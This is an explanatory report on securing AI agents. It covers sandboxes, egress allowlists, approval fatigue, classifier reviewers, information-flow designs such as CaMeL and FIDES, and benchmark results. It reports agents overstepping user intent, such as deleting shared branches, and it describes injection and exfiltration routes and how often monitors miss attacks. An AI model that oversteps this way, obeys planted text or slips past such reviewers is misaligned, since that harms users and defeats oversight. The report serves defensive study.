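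The usual remedy is to issue a credential for one session with only the permissions that session needs. In Claude Cowork, for example, the user's credentials stay on the host, and the virtual machine gets a reduced token that Anthropic can revoke without logging the user out. If the token leaks, whoever has it can do only what that session could do. OpenAI also ties Codex logins to the company's own workspace, which keeps the agent's activity in the company's logs.

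### Approved destinations

Egress controls restrict where a program can send data. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex starts with network access off. For its own staff, OpenAI allows a list of expected destinations, blocks some others, such as a public text-sharing site, and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar one. Web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of the live sites.

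A correct list of approved destinations can still let data out, as Anthropic learned from an outside report about Cowork. Cowork reaches the model through Anthropic's API, so the API's address was on the approved list. The proxy that enforced the list checked only the destination of each request. But the same address also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic customer's account, so data from a user's folder could go to someone else's account.

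Anthropic now treats approval of a destination as permission to use every function available there. It had previously assumed that approval meant only that the destination was safe to contact. It fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects requests to Anthropic and passes on only those that carry the session's own token, so a request with another account's credential fails. The check has to happen in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from any other customer.

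The repair was fairly easy for Anthropic because it runs both the agent and the service. An operator who approves a code-hosting site or a file-sharing service faces the same problem with software that someone else designed. The operator needs either a proxy that can interpret that service's requests, like the one described earlier that checks which branch Claude Code is uploading to, or a credential that works for only one account. Otherwise, the operator knows from the approved list which companies might receive the data, but not which of those companies' customers might.

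Anthropic adds that the virtual machine software and gVisor have been dependable, and that the failure was in the proxy it wrote itself.

### Caps on time, spending and requests

Caps limit how much an agent can do, regardless of whether any particular action is a good idea. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the limits that the main AI providers publish for developers. Anthropic's ranged from 50 requests a minute on its lowest tier to 4,000 on Tier 4, and Anthropic also lets customers set spending limits for each workspace. These caps apply to a customer's account or workspace, so one runaway task can still use up the whole allowance. An operator who wants a limit for each task usually has to add it to the workflow.

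Agents that can call other agents need a further cap. In LACUNA, a program can ask the model for another program, which can do the same, and so on indefinitely. Zhao and colleagues note that a hard task and an accidental endless loop can look the same from outside, so they let developers set a maximum depth. The cap has to be high enough to allow legitimate work but low enough to limit what the developer pays for a loop.

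Caps work well against harm that builds up, such as a large bill or thousands of unwanted messages, but they do little against harm that takes a single action, such as leaking a contract in one email.

### Asking a person

When no rule clearly allows or forbids an action, the workflow can stop and ask the user. Claude Code originally relied on this for almost everything, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of its requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer figure of 97%.

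Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, which suggests that they push back when the question seems worth their time.

Anthropic also tested directly whether people refuse dangerous permission requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a prepared environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue.

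Experienced users seem to supervise Claude differently from new users. They approve actions automatically about twice as often, but they also interrupt Claude more often while it is working. Supervising this way requires someone to watch Claude and notice when it goes off course.

Even an attentive user can approve only what they can see. Eykholt and colleagues tested a bug-fixing assistant that started work when a developer tagged a bug report. Its makers treated the tag as consent to everything the assistant then did. But a report can contain text that the web page doesn't display and the assistant still reads, so the developer could tag it without seeing everything the assistant received.

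One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut its permission requests by 84%, because commands that can't reach anything important don't need approval. A developer who used to see 100 requests a day would see 16, few enough that they might read each one.

### Asking a second model

The other remedy is to have a model review the requests. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

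Claude can read files and edit files inside the project without going through the classifier, because reading changes nothing and developers can undo edits through version control. For shell commands, web requests and most other actions, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the same action again with more careful reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the text that tools return, so Claude can't persuade it to approve an action and injected text in a web page can't reach it. But it also can't tell whether Claude looked up or made up the name of a job that Claude is trying to cancel.

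Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overeager actions, where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick decision alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding the second look reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in order to interrupt users far less often.

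At these rates, the classifier would block about 4 of every 1,000 harmless actions and miss about 170 of every 1,000 overeager ones. The second figure is rough because the sample had only 52 overeager actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Overeager and harmless actions aren't equally common in real work. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, then out of a million actions the classifier would block 830 of the 1,000 overeager ones, along with about 4,000 harmless ones. More than four in five blocks would be mistakes. This error rate is tolerable because a block doesn't end the session. Claude receives the refusal and the reason for it, and usually finds another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, control passes to the user.

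In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) probably hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

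The newer results are better, though they come from different tests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study of human testers, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed, so 110 would still have got through if both had reviewed every command. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of Apollo's attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings.

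Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

In OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, Codex keeps the same sandbox limits on files and network access, but a separate agent replaces the user as the reviewer when Codex asks to go beyond them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex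 found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. When the tests also included deletions and tampering, the refusal rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2%, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious.

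| Reviewer | What it reviewed | Harmful actions allowed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | A dangerous command planted in each session | 864 |
| Claude Code auto mode | The same commands | 110 |
| Claude Code auto mode | Real overeager actions | 170 |
| Claude Code auto mode | Artificial attempts to send data out | 57 |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial overeager actions | 97 |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial injections to run code, steal secrets or upload data | 7 |

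Only the first two rows come from the same test. The gap between 170 and 97 may be due more to the difference between real and artificial cases than to the quality of the reviewers.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review by running 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for Sol, so most of the difference came from the models. Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would have worked on Sol, whereas almost none would have worked on the Claude models even without auto mode. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

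Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and wouldn't protect against a model that was hiding its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

### Why policies are hard to write

A fixed rule avoids these errors of judgement, but users tend to write rules that are too broad. As of June 2026, about half of active Claude Code users in the terminal had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every command that starts Python, and a Python program can do almost anything the user can. Anthropic considers such a rule practically the same as allowing everything, and auto mode ignores it. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable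 minority of OpenAI's own staff had the same rule.

These users were probably more stuck than careless. A developer can't list in advance every Python program an agent will need, and approving them one at a time is tiresome.

This is difficult partly because people state tasks in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of a project's code. Claude started deleting the ones on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. A precise policy would have had to specify which branches Claude could delete, which the user hadn't thought about.

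The access an agent needs also changes during a task. An agent that is connecting two programs may find that it has to read documentation on another site. A fixed policy would leave it stuck, but if the agent can widen the policy whenever it finds a reason, an attacker can give it one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore requires that only an authorised user, administrator or developer can set the policy, and that nothing the agent reads can extend its permissions. The rule is sound, but it brings back the interruptions that automated review was meant to remove.

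The last difficulty is the semantic gap described earlier, which affects ideas such as "sensitive" and "harmful". A policy that blocks a folder called "contracts" will miss a contract pasted into a meeting note. Whether an action is harmful can also depend on facts outside the tool call. Uploading code to a team's private project is routine, but the same upload would be a leak if the project were public, so auto mode now checks whether the destination is public before it decides. Rules based on where data came from, covered in the next section, avoid part of this problem.

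### Letting a model write the policy

A language model can turn a sentence such as "refunds up to $500, within 90 days of purchase" into a formal rule in seconds. The argument for this is that the system then relies on the model's judgement only once, before the agent starts. Someone can read and test the rule, and ordinary software then applies it the same way every time.

In AWS's AgentCore, an administrator describes the rules in plain English, and a model drafts them in the policy language Cedar. Software then checks that each rule refers to real tools and arguments, and uses mathematical analysis to look for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. The model uses any errors to correct its draft. AWS reports that this significantly improves accuracy, but gives no figures.

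None of these checks can establish whether the rule matches what the administrator meant. If the model writes $5,000 instead of $500, the rule is still valid and consistent, but it is wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that existing systems typically have a model translate the policy without validating the result, so strict enforcement applies a policy that nobody has shown to be correct. The correct test would be whether the plain-English and formal versions agree on every possible decision, but no program can check this directly because the English is ambiguous. The paper suggests narrowing the problem by first specifying what terms such as "trusted site" refer to and by restricting the forms a policy can take, though it regards both as open research.

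The two sides partly agree, since the paper also calls for software that translates ordinary language into formal rules. Its main objection is to using those rules unchecked. That objection matters more when nobody reads the draft. A shop's refund policy rarely changes, and a manager can read the rule and notice an extra zero. When a model writes a new policy for every task, nobody is likely to read it, so the policy is only as reliable as the model.

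### What the platforms supply

Ansari's September 2026 survey covers the controls that AI providers offer to developers who build on their models. It uses documentation from 22 May and examines Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI in detail, and Amazon's Bedrock more briefly.

All four publish limits on requests and have procedures for restricting or suspending a customer's access. They also let developers define each tool's arguments in a structured format, which at least some of them enforce on their servers. The format can require a recipient to be a valid email address, but the developer's own policy has to check whether that address belongs to Maria.

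Customers mostly have to provide their own sandboxes. Ansari found that only OpenAI supplied a ready-made sandbox for agents on its developer platform, with its own files, shell and installed software. The other three companies mainly offered guidance. For example, Anthropic's tools for running commands and editing files define how the model requests an action, but the developer has to provide a safe place to carry it out. A company that builds its own agent on Claude therefore doesn't automatically get the isolation that Anthropic built for Claude Code or Cowork.

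The survey probably understates what Amazon offers. In describing tool permissions on Bedrock, it covers the structured formats and AWS's general access management system, but not AgentCore's policy service, which AWS had made generally available in March. Ansari also rates these controls as ready for use against misbehaving users, assuming that the company deploying the agent wants them to work. That company still has to choose the approved destinations, issue the narrow credentials and write the rules.

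## How does tracking where data came from keep it from steering a model?

An agent in a law firm may need to read confidential contracts and send email. A least-privilege policy would allow both, so the agent could email a contract to a stranger without breaking any access rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares access control to a gate because it controls only whether the agent can reach something. Information-flow control governs what happens to the data afterwards. It labels each piece of data by its origin or secrecy, carries the labels along as the agent copies and combines data, and checks them before each action.

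The paper examines eleven published attacks on real agents, including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code, and finds unsafe information flow in all eleven. The next most common failure in its summary table, excessive privilege, appears in six. The table and the written case studies disagree about three of the attacks, but only over which principles besides information flow they violated. The count for information flow is so high partly because the paper applies the term both to outsiders' instructions getting in and to secrets getting out. In one of the ChatGPT attacks, which involved both, text from an outside document got into the app's stored memories of the user, and the user's later conversations then leaked to an attacker's server. The app had good reason to read documents and to keep memories, but nothing checked what passed from the documents into the memories.

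### Labels and the "may flow to" rule

Labels usually record the data's integrity, meaning whether an attacker could have influenced it, and its confidentiality, meaning who may see it. Dorothy Denning published the standard scheme for ordinary programs in 1976. Several groups have since adapted it to agents, including a Microsoft team in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025).

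*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses a small version in its examples, with two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret. These give four possible labels: { } for data that is neither, {U}, {S}, and {U, S} for data that is both. Data with label ℓ may go to a destination with label *m* if ℓ ⊑ *m* (read as "ℓ may flow to *m*"), which here means that every mark in ℓ is also in *m*. Data labelled { } can therefore go anywhere. A public web form might have the label {U}, because it can take untrusted text but no secrets. The recipient field of a bank transfer might have the label {S}, because it can take private account details but nothing an outsider could have written.

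Trusted data sits at the bottom of this ordering because copying a trusted sentence into an untrusted web page doesn't harm anything that relies on trusted data, while copying untrusted text into trusted data might.

When a program combines data, the result's label is the join of the input labels, written ⊔. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then ℓ*z* = ℓ*x* ⊔ ℓ*y*. In the four-label scheme the join is the union of the marks, so a summary of a public web page ({U}) and a private contract ({S}) gets the label {U, S}.

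Real systems often need more detail than "secret" or "not secret". A label can list the people who may read the data, and the join of two labels is then the intersection of their lists. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. Integrity labels can list everyone who might have written the data, and their join is the union, because any of those people could have affected the result.

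### Tracing one request

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a test case from Google DeepMind's CaMeL, an agent design described below. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. If the notes are private and other people can edit them, the labels are as follows:

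| Data | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | { } | It comes from the user and contains no secrets |
| The meeting notes | {U, S} | Other people can edit them, and they are private |
| Bob's address | {U, S} | The agent took it from the notes |
| The document's name | {U, S} | The agent took it from the notes |
| The document | {U, S} | It is private, and an untrusted name decided which file the agent fetched |

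Before sending the email, the workflow compares these labels with the email tool's policy. If the policy requires a recipient without the U mark, the call fails the check, and the workflow can block it or show the user the address and ask whether to send the email. This decision is the same whether or not anyone has tampered with the notes, so the workflow doesn't need to check whether the text looks like an attack. The recipient would have passed if the user had typed Bob's address into the request.

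A separate problem is that the S mark would stop the document from going to anyone outside, including people who are supposed to have it. If the document instead has a list of permitted readers, the workflow can check whether Bob is on it.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use two rules that they consider sufficient for most practical tasks. The "trusted action" rule permits a call if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it or the arguments that matter. The "permitted flow" rule permits sending data if every recipient may already read it. For tools that send data out, they accept a call that satisfies either rule. A trusted decision can release a document to someone new, because it presumably reflects what the user wanted. If an injection has influenced the decision, the second rule still limits the data to people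 who may already read it. As Costa and colleagues point out, the second rule doesn't prevent the injection itself, so Maria could still receive a false summary.

### Why labels accumulate in a language model

In an ordinary program, a tracker can identify which numbers a total depends on. A language model reads its whole context, and any part of it might affect any word of the output. Costa and colleagues therefore give each reply the join of the labels on everything the model received. If the messages have labels ℓ₁ to ℓ*n*, the reply gets ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ*n*. This usually overstates the influence on the reply but never misses any of it.

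The reply then becomes part of the context for the next step, so the label can only rise. Suppose a user asks an agent to read their email, book a meeting room and message Maria. Once the first email from outside enters the context, everything the model produces is marked U. A policy that requires trusted actions will then block the booking and the message, even though the user asked for both before the agent had read anything. Security researchers call this label explosion. The workflow can ask the user to approve each blocked action, but that brings back the constant requests that people stop reading.

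Finer labels help only a little, because they still merge as soon as the model reads all the labeled data. Costa and colleagues allow each field in a tool's result its own label, so a time that the mail server recorded could count as trusted even if the message body doesn't. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a browsing agent could label text by the website it came from.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced the model's output. Costa and colleagues describe picking out the messages that influenced a reply and having the model answer again with only those, so the new reply can have a lower label. A second method would remove or alter an input and measure how much the agent's behaviour changes. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares the wording and meaning of earlier sources with the action the agent is about to take, so it can find a connection even after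 the model has paraphrased a source. It missed about 6.5% of the connections in its own tests. That may be good enough for reviewing what an agent did, but an attacker who can try many phrasings could keep going until the estimate misses one.

Most published designs avoid the problem by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context.

### Separating planning from reading

Simon Willison proposed the basic design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). It divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools.

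If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model first requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1`, and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model requests that the controller display `$VAR2` to the user. The privileged model chooses the actions but never receives the text of the email or the summary, so no instruction in them can change its choices.

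The summary, like the email, has to stay hidden because the quarantined model might have copied an injected instruction into it. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model must choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can verify that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo all the protection.

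The design also has a gap that Willison hadn't noticed, which the CaMeL paper demonstrates with the request about Bob. Without reading the notes, the privileged model correctly plans to find them, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. But an instruction hidden in the notes could make the quarantined model extract a different address, and the agent would then carry out the right steps but send the document to the wrong person. Separating the models protects the control flow (which steps run and in what order) but not the data flow (the values that pass between the steps).

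### CaMeL

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds labels for the data flow. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, before anything untrusted has arrived. For Bob's document, the plan might look like this:

```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
name    = ask_quarantined("the document Bob asked for", notes)
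doc     = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and makes its tool calls. It labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. When the quarantined model extracts an address from `notes`, the interpreter records the notes as a source of `address`. An injected instruction can change the address, but it can't remove that record or add a line to the program.

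Each tool has a policy, which is a small Python function. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the function receives the requested call, its arguments, and the arguments' recorded sources and readers, then returns a decision with a reason. On the last line of Bob's plan, the recorded sources show that the recipient came from the notes. If the user's policies already treat that address as trusted, the email can go out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user.

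Dividing the work this way can also protect privacy. Extracting an address is much easier than writing a program, so a small model on the user's own computer could do the extraction. The company that runs the larger planning model would then see the request but none of the private documents.

Someone still has to write and maintain the policies, and the CaMeL paper acknowledges that this burdens users. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't just add more AI, but says he is nervous about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. He has worked on application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's permission system confusing.

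CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may spend an hour analysing a security alert and then find that it lacks permission for the final step. CaMeLoT, software by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check before the program starts. It maps every order in which the plan's steps could run, marks which values would be untrusted at each point, and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as a ban on sending direct messages to untrusted recipients. If it finds one, the planning model receives that path and rewrites the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops by assuming that they could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. CaMeL still checks rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read the document that the agent fetches, while the program runs.

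### FIDES

A plan written in advance suits a request like the one about Bob, where the same steps work whatever the notes contain. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-independent. "Do the tasks on my to-do list" is data-dependent, because the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the list. Their system, FIDES, lets the model choose each step after seeing the previous result, as in the usual agent loop, but controls how much of each result the model sees.

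When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each part's label with the conversation's current label. If showing a part wouldn't raise the conversation's label, FIDES shows it to the model. Otherwise, FIDES stores the part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then do one of three things with the variable.

The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. To forward three emails to a colleague on Slack, for instance, the model requests the emails, then requests a message containing the stored emails. FIDES inserts the real text just before the call. The emails are untrusted, but they didn't influence the choice of tool or recipient, so a policy can require a trusted recipient and still accept untrusted content.

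The model can also query a quarantined model about the variable and fix the form of the answer in advance. A summary is free text and goes into a new variable, while a yes-or-no answer can carry only one bit of information. FIDES records the form in the answer's label, so a policy may accept a yes or no from an untrusted source where it would reject free text.

Finally, the model can open the variable and read it. The conversation then takes on the variable's label, and the policies restrict what the agent can do from that point on. Working through a to-do list usually requires this, since the model has to know what the tasks are. FIDES therefore handles more kinds of task than a design that never shows the planner untrusted text, but it only postpones label accumulation until the model needs to read something.

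FIDES doesn't give the model its policies, and Kolluri and colleagues found that agents like this cause unnecessary violations. An agent might open a variable early, almost by default, and the policies then block the rest of the task. Their own agent, Prudentia, gets a description of each tool's policy and the current label of its context. Before it opens a variable, it has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. Prudentia enforces policies the same way FIDES does, so a poor plan leads to an extra approval request for the user but doesn't weaken the protection.

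### LLMbda and the proof of noninterference

All of these designs depend on tracking every route by which data can affect a result. If the tracking misses a route, information can leak even when every individual check works. FIDES deliberately provides a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy, which covers secret data that moves directly into an output but not the influence of secrets on which actions the agent takes. Costa and colleagues argue that covering this influence too would block too many ordinary tasks. CaMeL has no comparable proof, and its paper calls for one.

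Garby and colleagues set out to prove the stronger guarantee for agents in general. They designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value has a label and every operation passes labels on. A conversation with a language model also has a label, the join of the labels on everything the program has sent it. If the model replies with code, the code runs under the conversation's label, so nothing it computes can have a lower one. When a program uses a secret to choose between two branches, whatever it computes in the chosen branch also counts as secret.

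Two operations on conversations replace the fixed pair of models. `fork` saves the current conversation, lets the program carry on a separate one, and then restores the original. `clear` empties the conversation. To quarantine a suspicious email, a program forks, clears, and asks the model about the email. The main conversation never contains the email's text and keeps its low label, while the answer comes back marked as untrusted. A developer can therefore write the two-model design in a few lines, or a different design, and the same tracking applies.

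Strict tracking makes it awkward for an agent to correct its own mistakes. Agents normally fix broken code by reading the error message, but an error from a run on real data carries that data's labels, and the next attempt would inherit them. The test agent that Garby and colleagues built avoids this by first running its draft on invented data, with a file reader that returns placeholder text and a payment tool that does nothing. Once the draft works, the agent writes the final version without having seen any real data.

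The guarantee they prove is a form of noninterference. Take an observer who can see only data up to some label *m*. If two runs start from states that look the same to this observer, the results should look the same too. Since language models choose their words partly at random, the comparison has to be between the probabilities of each result:

```
x₀ ∼ₘ x₁   ⟹   Pₘ(x₀) = Pₘ(x₁)
```

Here x₀ ∼ₘ x₁ means the two starting states look the same to the observer, and Pₘ(*x*) is the probability of each result as the observer sees it. If the observer sees only trusted data, the formula means that changing the text of an untrusted email can't change any trusted result or its likelihood. If the observer sees only public data, it means that changing a secret can't affect anything public.

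LLMbda satisfies a slightly weaker version, because a failed label check stops the program, and whether a run finishes can depend on hidden data. Garby and colleagues therefore require the two sets of probabilities to be compatible, which means that taking the higher probability for each outcome gives a total of no more than 100%. Suppose an agent contacts Maria by email 70% of the time and by chat 28% of the time, and stops early in the other 2% of runs. After someone changes an untrusted document, the figures are 68% and 30%, and 2% of runs still stop early. The higher figures are 70% for email and 30% for chat, which add up to 100%, so the two sets are compatible. If every run finished and the split moved from 70–30 to 60–40, the higher figures would be 70% and 40%, which add up to 110%, so the theorem rules this out. In general, the two sets can differ by at most the chance that a run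 doesn't finish, averaged across the two sets, and if every run finishes they must be identical.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running, and it holds even if the model misbehaves. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, has checked each step of the proof. A second theorem connects the proof to the interpreter that runs the agent, so the result applies to the working software and not only to a description of it.

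It does rest on some assumptions:

- The developer has labelled every source correctly. If a tool returns a stranger's text without the U mark, LLMbda treats it as trusted.
- Every sensitive tool checks the labels on its inputs. The language tracks labels everywhere, but the developer has to decide that a payment tool should reject untrusted recipients.
- The mathematical model matches the outside world. It treats each reply as a random draw that depends only on the conversation so far, and it treats files and web pages as part of the program. Garby and colleagues list the second simplification as a limitation.

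### Letting exceptions through

Strict noninterference would make many ordinary requests impossible. If a user asks an agent to pay the amount on an invoice, text written by an outsider has to determine how much the agent pays. Information-flow systems therefore allow two kinds of authorised exception. Endorsement lets untrusted data count as trusted for a stated purpose, and declassification lets secret data go to people who couldn't otherwise see it.

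The safest endorsements limit how much information the data can carry. In one example from Garby and colleagues, an agent replies to an email and uses a category for the subject line. A quarantined model picks the category, and the program endorses the answer after mapping it to a fixed list. With *n* categories, an attacker controls at most log₂ *n* bits, so a list of eight allows three bits. The attacker can cause the model to pick the wrong category but can't add a new one. Even one bit can do damage, though, if it decides whether the agent pays an invoice.

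In LLMbda, each endorsement is a command in the program, so a reviewer can search for it. In FIDES, a policy may accept any sufficiently small answer. Garby and colleagues criticise this because a reviewer can't tell from a given run whether the policy let through a harmless exception or a real leak. This option was switched off in FIDES's own evaluation.

Users can also endorse data themselves. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks, each of which needs a protected tool. By endorsing the email, the user approves it once instead of approving ten separate actions, but that one approval also covers anything in the email that the user didn't notice. Prudentia can skip the approval prompt when it only needs to read something and won't take any protected actions afterwards.

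Kolluri and colleagues chose not to give Prudentia a matching way to declassify data. Whether sharing private information is appropriate depends heavily on who receives it and why, so they have the user approve the specific message instead of releasing the data in general.

A further theorem about LLMbda shows that the guarantee for secret data still holds whatever the program endorses and whatever the attacker writes. The protection against steering is weaker, because nothing in the language stops a planning model from endorsing too much. The test agent writes its own endorsements, but does so before reading any outside data. When a user tells it to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file, the plan has to endorse the file's contents, so an attacker who has replaced the file receives the payment.

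### Authentic sources can still be unsafe

A digital signature can show that a manual came from the company that makes the product, or that a code change came from a project's maintainer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that such evidence could justify less restrictive labels, but warns that it establishes only where the data came from. A signed code change may still contain a maintainer's mistake, or be an attack signed with the maintainer's stolen key.

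The user is the hardest case, because all of these designs treat the user's messages as trusted. Willison warned in 2023 that his design would fail if someone tricked a user into pasting in an attacker's text. This happened in the phishing exercise at Anthropic, where an employee pasted in an emailed prompt and Claude sent out cloud credentials. An information-flow system would have labelled that prompt as trusted. The two rules from Kolluri and colleagues would then have allowed the upload, since they require only a trusted decision to release data. A stricter policy, which Costa and colleagues also describe, requires both a trusted decision and an authorised recipient. It would have blocked the upload if someone had labelled the credentials as secret, but it would also block a user from deliberately sending a document to someone new.

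*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) replaces the division into trusted and untrusted with a record of who influenced each action. The agent may act only if everyone who influenced the action has permission to take it under the organisation's existing access rules. In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in Ben's report. Both of them influenced the update, so both need permission to change the record. CaMeL checks whether its policy accepts a value that came from Ben's report, while Conflux checks whether Ben could have made the change himself. The existing access rules already cover what Ben may change, so nobody has to write a new policy.

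They also argue that a defence needs this kind of record. The agent could read exactly the same document in two runs, written in one by a colleague with permission for the action and in the other by an attacker without it. A fixed rule based only on the text and the user's request must give the same result both times, so it either allows the attacker's action or refuses the colleague's. The two cases differ in who wrote the document, which the text alone can't reliably show.

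Conflux doesn't stop people from misusing permissions they already have, and its guarantee depends on an accurate record of every input that influenced the model. Pasted text makes that record inaccurate. In the phishing exercise, the workflow would have listed the employee as the author of the attacker's prompt, so Conflux would have checked only the employee's permissions.

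## How well do provenance-based defences work, and what do they cost?

Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and others derived from it. *AgentDojo* simulates an agent's work in an office, a Slack group, a travel agency and a bank, each with working tools and invented data, such as an inbox or a list of payments. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. To test security, the researchers planted instructions in text that the agent would read during a task. Each instruction had a goal, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing the user tasks with these goals produced 629 test cases.

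After each run, ordinary code checks the inbox or bank account to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

Neither result means much alone. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%. A weak model can also look safe, because it may try to follow an injected instruction and fail. In the original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

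Results also depend on the mix of test cases. One simple defence had the model choose its tools before it read anything untrusted, which cut attack success to 7.5%. It worked largely because many user tasks required only reading data, while the attacks required sending or changing something. The defence couldn't help in the 17% of cases where the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

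### CaMeL's results since 2025

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, writes its plan before reading untrusted data and then labels every value. It did well on the AgentDojo benchmark in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was much more secure than defences that choose tools in advance, mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request, with a comparatively small drop in tasks completed.

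Two injections still succeeded in that evaluation. Garby and colleagues explain that in one, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a document. In the other, the agent only quoted a hotel review that contained the attacker's text, and AgentDojo counted the matching words as a successful attack.

Later tests showed a larger drop in task completion. Garby and colleagues used the 16 banking tasks to test Randori, an agent they wrote in their language LLMbda. They paired each task with nine attacks and ran every pair three times on each of three models, making 1,296 attacked runs. Two attacks succeeded. Without attacks, Randori completed its task in 36 of 48 runs on two of the models and 31 of 48 on the third.

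They also ran CaMeL on two of these models. It completed 32 and 34 of 48 runs with its policy checks off, about the same as Randori, but only 18 on each model with the checks on. The 48 runs are only 16 tasks repeated three times, so each rate is uncertain by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points either way. The drop is still fairly convincing because it appeared on both models with the same tasks.

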